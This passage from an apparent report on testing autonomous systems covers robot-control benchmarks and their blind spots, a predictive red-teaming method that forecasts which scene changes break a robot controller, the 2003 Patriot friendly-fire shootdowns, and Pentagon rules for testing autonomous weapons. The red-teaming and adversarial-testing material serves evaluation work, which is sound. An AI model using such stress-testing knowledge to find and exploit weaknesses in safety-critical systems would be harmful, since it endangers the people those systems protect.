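The gap has since narrowed. On LIBERO-Plus, the best model that Fei and colleagues tested without extra training, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.6% of tasks. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026), a company's account of its own model, gives 89.6%. The weakest areas improved most, from 56.4% to 84.8% for camera changes and from 31.9% to 85.5% for a changed starting pose. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the altered ones, a gap of about 10 points, compared with more than 27 for OpenVLA-OFT.

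Other new models have much wider gaps between their scores on original and altered tasks. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on the original tasks and 82.5% on the altered ones. The model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) reaches 69.2% overall, falling from 80.4% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 53.3% at the hardest. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six models and found that camera changes still cut average success to 58%. Its most robust model ranked below several others on the original tasks, so a buyer choosing by those scores would not have picked it.

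A successor test, *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), focuses on hardware setup. When the testers moved the camera, one model's score on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 96.6% to 8.6%.

LIBERO-PRO remains harder. The next table compares RageVLA and the model in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) with the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested. The developers of each newer model tested it themselves.

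| Change (success in %) | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look of the objects | 93 | 91 | 96 | 72 | 60 |
| Wording | 97 | 91 | 96 | 93 | 73 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 | 86 | – |
| Positions swapped | 0 | 0 | 21 | 59 | 58 |
| Goal changed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 52 | 57 |

Both newer models do far better than their predecessors when objects move or the goal changes, but worse when objects look different. RageVLA's results probably reflect its training data. Singh and Kanjilal generated 132,610 extra demonstrations with objects and furniture placed almost anywhere within reach, so RageVLA no longer assumes a fixed layout. They did not vary colours or textures. On LIBERO's long tasks with altered objects, RageVLA succeeds in 45% of attempts, compared with 92% for π0.5.

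Fei and colleagues had seen the same pattern. They trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations generated with the same tools as their test. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% after camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% after changes to the starting pose. Developers can learn from a public benchmark which assumptions the testers will break, information that SAIL-ON's organisers tried to keep secret. Higher scores on a public benchmark therefore partly measure preparation, and they are weaker evidence of how a system will handle unannounced changes.

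RageVLA has also replaced one assumption with another, that its list of every object and its position is correct. A separate part of its software produces this list, and the controller acts on it. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the listed positions but left the camera images unchanged, success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This is good evidence that the controller uses current positions rather than remembered ones, but it also means that a wrong list will mislead it, as a wrong distance misled the Crazyflie nano-drone.

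General-purpose AI models now do better than these specialised controllers in simulation. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a language model writes and debugs a program for each task. When the goals were changed, its programs succeeded in 95% of attempts on one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks and 45% on another. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly. The model could study the training demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It scored above 95% on the LIBERO family of tests, including LIBERO-PRO.

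That system has almost closed the gap in simulation, but doing so takes time and money. On one of the related tests, an attempt took nearly an hour and about a million tokens, which the researchers price at roughly a dollar. The simulation paused while the model deliberated, so the tests never broke the assumption that nothing changes in the meantime. On real robots, without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. Some repeated attempts ended in protective stops, and others overheated the motors.

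### Forecasting failures from edited pictures

Testing dozens of changes to a scene on a real robot takes weeks of work. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose a four-step method to predict, without staging the changes, which ones will make a controller fail.

1. Take pictures that the robot's cameras recorded at the start of normal runs. An image generator edits them according to a written request, such as adding a person close to the table. It makes four versions of each, and a second AI model picks the best or rejects them all.

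2. Feed the edited pictures into the controller and read out its internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes before it chooses a movement. The anomaly score of a picture is the distance between its numbers and those of the most similar normal pictures.

3. Set a threshold so that the share of normal pictures above it equals the controller's normal failure rate. For a controller that succeeds in 65% of normal attempts, that share is 35%.

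4. Count the edited pictures above the threshold. If *α<sub>f</sub>* is their share for a change *f*, the forecast success rate is

$$\hat{R}_f = 1 - \alpha_f$$

If 60 of 100 pictures edited to show blue light lie above the threshold, the forecast for blue light is 40%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on two controllers that grasp objects from a table. They chose 12 changes: three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing nearby and a different table height. They then made the changes physically and ran at least 20 trials of each, more than 500 in all. The method's ranking of the changes correlated with the real ranking at 0.8 for one controller and 0.7 for the other. Its predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first controller and 19 for the second.

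The method's ranking is useful because it is hard to guess which changes to a scene will affect a controller most. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one controller's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close by had almost no effect. The method correctly predicted that the table height would matter far more.

An average error of 19 points is too large for deciding whether a robot is safe to use, since a forecast of 60% could easily mean 41% or 79%. Some of the error comes from the trials themselves, because a robot that succeeds half the time can score anywhere from about 30% to 70% in 20 attempts by chance. The forecasts are better suited to deciding what to test or train first. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new demonstrations under each of the three changes with the lowest forecast success, and success under those changes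 rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose with lights and tables of other colours.

Lohn warned that detecting an unfamiliar input reveals little about how a system will perform. Majumdar and colleagues partly address this problem by measuring unfamiliarity inside the controller and basing the threshold on the controller's known failure rate. Their method predicts how often the controller will fail but cannot identify which attempts will fail. It also cannot account for changes that are not visible in a picture, such as a heavier object. The edited pictures have faults too, such as shadows that do not move when the light does.

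### What a success score leaves out

All of these tests score finished tasks. Zhou and colleagues define success with a rule *G* that equals 1 when the scene *s<sub>t</sub>* at time *t* satisfies the instruction *l*, and 0 otherwise. With a time limit *H*, the score is the probability

$$J = \Pr\left[\exists\, t \in \{0,\dots,H\} : G(s_t, l) = 1\right]$$

The robot succeeds if the scene matches the goal at any moment before time runs out, regardless of how the robot achieved this. A robot that sweeps a glass off the table on its way to the bowl still counts as successful if it reaches the goal. Even if a controller grasps as reliably with a person beside the table as without one, the success rate doesn't measure whether the arm kept a safe distance from the person.

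A robot never earns credit for stopping. If the salad dressing is missing, a robot that halts scores zero, the same as one that grasps at empty air. LIBERO-PRO includes some impossible tasks by accident. In one version, the testers moved the target 35 cm, which put it beyond the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. The acceptable action would be to stop and report the problem, but Singh and Kanjilal had to count all of those attempts as failures.

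Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which shares only its name with DARPA's programme, covers much of what these scores omit. It tests whether an AI model that might control a robot recognises an unsafe instruction or situation. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues built it from everyday pictures, hospital injury reports and invented dilemmas (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). In one question, a school caretaker has just mopped a hallway before the students change classes. The model has to judge two instructions, one to put up "Wet Floor" signs and the other to leave without doing so.

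The original benchmark has 2,273 test instructions, and people have labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues gave models a "constitution", a set of written rules of conduct, and the best combination of model and constitution agreed with the human labels 84.3% of the time. This figure doesn't separate missed dangers from needless objections.

Many of these questions are easier than the situations they describe because their wording suggests that something may be wrong. A model is asked whether an instruction is undesirable, or which action is potentially unsafe, but a robot in a kitchen gets no such warning. A model can also reject some instructions from the text alone, without looking at the picture, such as one to grab a chainsaw and swing it around.

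*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which includes videos of developing danger and questions about the limits of a particular robot's body. According to *ARC*, models did better with text than with video, and none reasoned adequately about what a specific robot body can safely do. Models small enough to run on the robot scored lower than large ones in a data centre.

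*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach as several layers, in which a model reasons about safety and separate low-level systems prevent collisions. Testing the model's safety reasoning therefore doesn't establish that the arm will stop, even if the model answers correctly.

### A test that combines the two

A combined test would change the scene, give an instruction that may or may not be safe, and score what the robot does. Suppose the testers tell the robot to "put the plastic bowl on the stove" and do not mention danger. They run the test with the stove off and with a burner lit, then repeat both runs with the camera moved to a position where a flame would still be visible. The robot should place the bowl if the stove is off, but if a burner is lit, it should leave the bowl where it is or ask.

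A robot that always obeys fails both scenes with the burner lit, and one that always refuses fails both scenes with the stove off. A third robot might recognise the flame only from the usual camera position. LIBERO-Plus would not detect this fault because it never penalises a robot for finishing a task, and a question about a single picture would not detect it because the camera does not move. Multiplying the robot's scores on the two benchmarks would not help much either, because Fei and colleagues found that two changes together do more harm than their separate effects predict.

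Testers would also have to record what happens during each task, such as spills, the force of each contact and the distance to people. They would need to include some impossible tasks, with the bowl missing or out of reach, and give the robot full marks for stopping.

Parts of such a test exist. On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how an AI agent that directs a robot handles safety and resolves uncertainty. It comes closer to such a test than the earlier versions because it examines an agent's conduct as well as its judgement. *ARC* cautions that it does not certify a whole robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site. It is unclear whether ASIMOV-Agentic also moves cameras and objects as LIBERO-Plus does.

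Researchers testing GPT-6 Astra built a prototype test in which a robot gets household tasks without demonstrations and time keeps passing while it deliberates. The testers judge how useful the outcome is instead of checking for one fixed end state. Astra sometimes lost track of changes it had caused, such as a refrigerator it had left open, which would not affect a LIBERO score. But the prototype's stated principles do not cover unsafe instructions, and it is unconfirmed whether anyone has published a test with all of these elements.

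## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen. The crews believed they were firing at missiles. Several assumptions behind Patriot did not hold in the war, and the inquiries produced enough evidence to work out which test might have exposed the danger beforehand.

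A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station. Its computer follows each object as a "track" and classifies it partly by how it flies. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment can also send a radio query, and a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, which makes it an autonomous weapon system.

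### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. It had about one minute to decide whether to fire, which its rules of engagement allowed in self-defence.

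Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a human approved the launch. But the crew had little information to check the computer's classification against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The battery also had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

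The crew could have waited, and the board thought the computer would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the target had really been a missile. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

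### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, a British commander assured his crews that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement" (UPI, 2003). Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this left the automatic mode on but prevented a launch until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

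On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning from a mission near Karbala. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what the Patriot crew saw. Riggs had reported from inside the battalion earlier in the war but relied on unnamed sources for that night. They told him that the display showed a ballistic missile heading for the crew's battery and that several batteries were tracking it. Seconds before the predicted impact, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready status.

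According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order made them fire. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen two missiles launched and died six seconds later.

The crew could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked. Riggs's sources said that another battery, about 100 miles to the south, then saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 change to a missile symbol. Its officers had more time, and they examined the flight data and held their fire despite an order to launch.

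The accounts disagree about what the computer had tracked. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command concluded that two batteries and the command post had all mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the computer had tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that the Patriot missile's own seeker found the jet. But his earlier *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) said the jet itself was misclassified. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the disagreement may never be settled.

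### The assumptions that failed

| Assumption | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft answer IFF queries | Established: the board found a fault in the jet's IFF. A power failure is only its likeliest explanation | No cause established in the published findings |
| Friendly aircraft do not match the rules for classifying missiles | Established: the jet's descent matched them | Central Command's finding, but Hawley's later account contradicts it |
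| Few nearby radars interfere with one another | Not among the board's contributory factors | Inferred by Hawley and Scharre |
| The expected threat justifies largely automatic operation | Established for the war as a whole; its effect on this launch is inferred | Established for the war as a whole; automatic firing in this case rests on Hawley and Scharre |

The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed, so they could not follow the procedure for flying without it. The Patriot's classification rules made the fault more dangerous. Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, but the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

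The interference explanation is less certain. Scharre calls it likely and suggests the Army may have used its radars in a non-standard arrangement. Central Command's published summary does not explain the error.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of coalition aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements because real missiles were so rare, even though they amounted to only one per 20,500 sorties.

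Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, asked why Patriot was targeting aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft had taken off. But a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved either jet, because the crews did not know they were shooting at aircraft.

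Matching reports from different batteries also misled the operators. Central Command found that these reports made them increasingly confident that there was a missile near Karbala. Matching reports are much weaker evidence when the batteries share data or their software makes the same mistake.

### What earlier tests had covered

Patriot was tested several times with missing or unreliable identification friend or foe (IFF). In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, the military jammed both IFF and radio. When friendly jets strayed into zones reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50% of the time, according to UPI. With IFF restored, the share fell to 6%. The National Research Council called the levels of simulated friendly fire in an August 1993 test unacceptably high. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted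 friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000.

IFF also failed without deliberate jamming. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), too many queries had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier exercises and tests. The Defense Science Board had seen the same poor performance in many training exercises and could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

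Testers had studied the effect of waiting before firing in a simulation presented in 1995. In it, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile ones for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds cut the likelihood of friendly fire by 86% without letting more hostile aircraft through. But this rule was for aircraft, and the crew that shot down the Tornado thought it faced a missile and had about a minute in total.

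Hawley's 2007 report says operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught its operators about it.

False tracks also appeared before the invasion, though not in a planned test. A battery in Jordan saw them, but the Army did not tell units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs also saw false tracks in Kuwait, and heard a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, explain that he could not reproduce them for practice. None of the published accounts describes a test in which an isolated crew faced a friendly jet that appeared as an incoming missile, or a test with interfering radars.

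### The missing test

Testers would have had to break the assumption deliberately to find the problem, because ordinary missions past a battery would rarely have exposed it. If the risk per flight were the war's one in 20,500, they would need about 61,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one shootdown.

The test would break the assumption that an object is a missile if it matches the missile rules and does not answer an IFF query. Testers would connect a real control station, run by an ordinary crew, to a simulator. Without telling the crew, they would simulate a jet flying the published return route with its transponder off. A baseline run would repeat the flight with the transponder on. The testers would then remove the Mode 1 codes and the data link to headquarters to recreate the Tornado's case.

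Each friendly scene also needs a matching one with a real missile.

| What the crew sees | What is really there | Acceptable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply | Friendly jet descending to its base | No launch; the crew checks the track and asks other units |
| Anti-radiation missile, no IFF reply | Anti-radiation missile | Launch in time, or another defence that works |
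| Ballistic missile heading for the battery | A false track, with a friendly jet nearby | No launch; the crew checks the speed and other radars |
| Ballistic missile heading for the battery | Ballistic missile | Launch in time |

The false-track scenario should start with the launchers on standby and include the order to bring them to ready. If Patriot fires when the crew does not expect a launch, the standby procedure has failed. Because the inquiries do not settle which error occurred, the testers should also run a version in which the computer tracks the jet itself as a ballistic missile.

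An Army general described the operators' job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," so the scenes should also appear during long shifts of routine traffic.

A reasonable pass criterion is that the system makes no launches that endanger a friendly jet and defends in time against at least 90% of the real missiles. The 90% is only an example. The Air Force and the Army should agree on the figure before the test, because mistaken launches endanger pilots and missed missiles endanger ground troops.

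The number of runs matters too. If *r* is the largest failure rate the testers will accept, they need *n* runs without a failure such that

$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly } n \ge \frac{3}{r}$$

Sixty clean runs would therefore show with 95% confidence that a crew in this situation fires on a friendly jet less than 5% of the time. That rate may still be too high. If one sortie in 1,000 met these conditions, a war like this one would include 41 such encounters, and at a 5% failure rate crews would shoot down about two aircraft. Showing that the expected loss is below a tenth of an aircraft would take more than 1,200 clean runs.

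The Army had at most 40 batteries in Iraq, too few to test a large number of crews by surprise. But it could run the classification software thousands of times without a crew and count how often it mistakes a friendly jet for a missile. Tests with crews would then measure how often people catch the error.

The crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules, so a failed test run would not necessarily be the crew's fault. If a real missile and a friendly jet look the same until it is too late to fire, training cannot enable the crew to pass both scenes. The Army would then have to give the crew better information or restrict when Patriot may fire.

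### Was the test obvious only in hindsight?

Scharre argues that accidents like these are "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody expected. It is easy to name the failure that somebody should have tested once a disaster has happened, but until then it is one of a vast number of possible combinations.

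This is a good reason to doubt that testers would have foreseen the F/A-18's loss in detail, especially if a Patriot missile launched at a false track hit a real jet by chance. The argument is weaker for the Tornado. By 2003, the Army knew from exercises that IFF often failed and from operational tests that Patriot misclassified tracks. Testers could have combined the two failures without predicting that one British aircraft would have a faulty power supply. Scharre himself considers the IFF failure and the operators' excessive trust in the computer preventable, though perhaps not the misidentification.

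Hawley also says he warned the Army in 1992 about its reliance on the automatic mode, and that an investigator later told him his paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account of an unpublished paper, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. The earlier test results are better evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory. Even Hawley says his field can predict the kinds of error well, but not when or how often they will occur.

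The new standby procedure would have been simpler to test. An order to make the launchers ready could start an automatic launch, and the Army had about ten days between the shootdowns to rehearse that order without live missiles.

### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request permission, so the order protected aircraft by largely preventing Patriot from being used. Patriot units did not need to intercept any more ballistic missiles during that campaign. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

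The RAF commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended an identification friend or foe (IFF) check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing the inquiry's recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for IFF repairs, safe return corridors and more control for Patriot's operators. It also called for training with "unbriefed surprises", which is close to testing whether the system still acts acceptably when its initial assumptions are broken.

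The Army revised Patriot's software, added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley disagreed a year later, reporting that training was not much longer than before and that crews still made similar errors in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

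## What the Pentagon's rules and guidebooks require

When Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003, the Pentagon had no general policy on weapons that can pick their own targets. It issued its first such policy, DoD Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and has updated it since.

### The version in force

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023, is the latest directive known to be in force. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still called it the current directive in June 2026, so the Pentagon did not replace it in 2025.

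The rules described here are those of the 2023 directive, which was due to be updated by early September 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* treated the update as pending in late July, and it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

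The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". Senator Ruben Gallego doubts that a rushed revision can deliver both. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset a revision that shortens testing. He also warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate a hastily fielded system into killing allied soldiers or local civilians, because such an incident could lose the United States its access to bases abroad. An enemy who knows a weapon's built-in assumptions can deliberately break them, so it makes sense for testers to break them first.

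### What testers have to establish

The directive requires weapons to go through developmental testing, which looks for faults during design, and operational testing, which takes place under realistic conditions before fielding. These tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against adaptive adversaries, stays within its limits and rarely fails in a harmful way. The rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

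An adaptive adversary keeps changing its methods after seeing the weapon at work, whereas SAIL-ON's evaluators made one lasting change per trial. Enemy radar crews might switch off their radars on the first day of a drone campaign and put out decoys on the second. Testers therefore need a red team, a group assigned to make the system fail as an opponent would, and must let that team learn between runs. The directive specifies only "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so somebody has to judge which ones an enemy could realistically use. If the developer makes that judgement, it could exclude a countermeasure that would defeat its weapon.

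The directive defines acceptable action most clearly in terms of time and place. A weapon must complete an attack within the period, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander clears an armed drone to attack inside a four-kilometre square for 20 minutes. It starts an approach in minute 19, but a headwind means it will arrive in minute 22. The drone may end the attack or request input from an operator. If the testers also jam the radio, it can no longer get that input and must end the attack.

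That test is easy to stage, but it relies on the drone's clock and position being right. Under satellite interference, the drone may attack outside the square while its software reports that it is inside. Testing only with headwinds will not reveal this failure.

A system can also stay within a limit after the reason for that limit no longer applies. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones are still in the right area, but it is unclear whether they may hunt individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The directive's "other relevant" constraints could cover this case if the commander had made the attack conditional on the tanks staying together. Otherwise, testers have no agreed standard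 for scoring what the drones do.

The directive defines "failure" broadly. Its list of causes includes jamming, decoys, lost communications, human error and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so a developer can't dismiss a bad result because nobody foresaw the situation. Testers must also analyse emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts without anyone having programmed it. They can search the records of other tests for unexpected actions, since they can't write a test case for something unanticipated.

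The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon that never fires does not pass. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, and leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to research that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees. DARPA's ASIMOV programme, which began a year later, had to ask its contractors to propose levels.

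For weapons with AI, testers must check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". If those requirements mention rain and darkness but not snow, a weapon can satisfy this provision without being tested in snow, although the general rule that test conditions be realistic might still require a snow test.

### Testing again after a change

After a weapon's first operational test, any further changes to it must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that they haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive describes changes in terms of operating states. An armed drone's states might be patrol, track, attack and return. Engineers record which states can lead to which others in a table called a state transition matrix.

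Suppose a software update adds a fifth state in which the drone waits near a target. The testers have to examine how the drone behaves while waiting, and also how it enters and leaves that state, because it might now be able to go from waiting to attacking without the check that used to come before an attack. Four states allow at most 12 transitions and five allow 20, so one new state can add eight. The directive allows for a complete new operational test when the matrix changes, but does not always require one.

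Learned software fits this scheme less well because retraining a neural network can change what the drone attacks without adding a state or a transition. The general rule on changes still applies, but someone has to decide how much testing is "appropriate" for a network whose documented states have not changed.

Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that needs senior approval, the reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible because tests will miss some faults. However, each correction also needs testing. A unit that discovers a dangerous fault in the field wants the new software the same day, but testers need time to check whether it introduces another fault.

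A weapon's surroundings can change while its software stays the same, so the service that owns it must arrange monitoring that shows when a new environment calls for more tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational test office, sets the standards for collecting data after fielding and decides what some of the retesting involves. The director also approves the operational test plans of major programmes and of others the Pentagon has placed under the office's oversight. Other, smaller programmes must still test, but the directive does not give the office authority to approve their plans.

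### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before fielding, the second-stage officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.

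If there is an urgent military need, any of these four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The waiver clause mentions the review requirements but not the section on testing.

| System | Senior review | Testing under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes | Required twice, unless the deputy secretary waives it | Required |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Not required | Required |
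| Operator-supervised weapon defending bases, crewed platforms or drones against objects such as missiles | Not required | Required |
| Weapon using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | Not required | Required |
| Unarmed drone | Not covered | Not covered |

Urgency therefore does not formally excuse anyone from testing, but a waiver removes the requirement that three people outside the programme check that the testing was good enough. Those same three officials are the ones who may request the waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent, and DefenseScoop reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often anyone has used the waiver.

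The last row of the table includes the patrol drone. The directive does not apply to it, although other units attack the targets it marks.

An approval also depends on assumptions about the weapon and how it will be used. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Commanders also need approval to move a weapon out of an exempt class. That second rule matters because some weapons can do more than their users let them. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision to attack. A change in orders could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon without any change to its software.

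### What a system can do and what it won't do

The directive calls for confidence that a weapon will not do certain things, which military testers have less practice establishing. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, notes that they have usually concentrated on what a system can do. Tate considers autonomy closer to the problem faced by engineers of safety-critical systems, who concentrate on confirming what a system won't do.

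A single hit shows testers that a missile can hit a tank at 40 kilometres, but even a hundred hits on tanks give them very little evidence about whether it will ever attack a bus. To test that, they need scenes with buses in them and a written requirement that the missile must not attack one. Tate calls requirements like this "negative requirements" and lists ways of specifying them among the immediate research priorities.

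The older methods also work less well as systems grow more complicated. Exhaustive testing, for example, tries every combination of conditions. Twelve conditions, such as wind and light, with five settings each produce 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, combinations. Testing them all at one simulated run per second would take nearly eight years, and a battlefield involves many more than 12 conditions.

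Testers usually pick well-spread combinations of conditions and infer what happens between them, a method called design of experiments. Tate argues that this can fail for autonomous systems because testers don't know all the conditions that matter and can't assume that behaviour changes smoothly from one tested point to the next. For example, the robot arm that Majumdar and colleagues tested was so sensitive to the height of its table that good results at two heights would be weak evidence of good results at a height in between.

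Tate points out that run-time monitors interact with the functions they check, and that this interaction also needs testing, so adding monitors does not remove the difficulty.

He recommends examining how a system reaches a decision as well as the result, because good reasons carry over to untested situations. He cites a study of PilotNet, a neural network from the chipmaker NVIDIA that steers a car using camera images. The network made almost no use of the road surface and relied on features that showed where the road was not. A tester who knows this can look for a road without such features, perhaps one across a snowy plain, which there would be no reason to try knowing only that the car stayed in its lane.

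### The two guidebooks of 2025

The Pentagon's developmental testers published two guidebooks in 2025 to help government test teams with these problems. The guidebooks are advisory, so a programme can depart from them without breaking the directive.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can have large effects, and the components depend on their training data in complicated ways. Developers also keep changing the components, so testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. The guidebook's remedies include involving testers while the model is still being trained, writing testable requirements, and using formal methods, mathematical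 techniques for proving properties of software.

The guidebook excludes systems whose only AI consists of rules written by people, treating them as ordinary software. This division of labour is defensible, but it doesn't mean that such systems are safe from broken assumptions, since Patriot's classification rules were of this kind. The first edition also postpones generative AI and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a sequence of choices in a changing and perhaps hostile environment. A weapon that faces an adaptive enemy might well use reinforcement learning.

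The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers whole machines that act in the physical world, including those that follow complex written rules and unarmed ones such as the patrol drone. It warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and that opaque software leads to "unknown performance in untested scenarios".

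For untested scenarios, it recommends several methods that work best together. In adversarial testing, people or software look for ways to defeat the system. Outlier search looks for unusual results, and boundary testing looks for the conditions at which good behaviour turns bad. Failure path testing examines what happens after something has gone wrong. A team could use adversarial testing to discover that false satellite signals confuse a drone, boundary testing to find out how strong the signals must be, and failure path testing to check whether the drone still gets home.

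The results can then set operating limits. The guidebook includes task-based certification, under which a system might be cleared to survey a harbour by day but not to escort ships at night. The guidebook also recommends run-time assurance for when a system leaves its limits, using the combination of monitors and fallbacks that Collins used on its taxiing aircraft.

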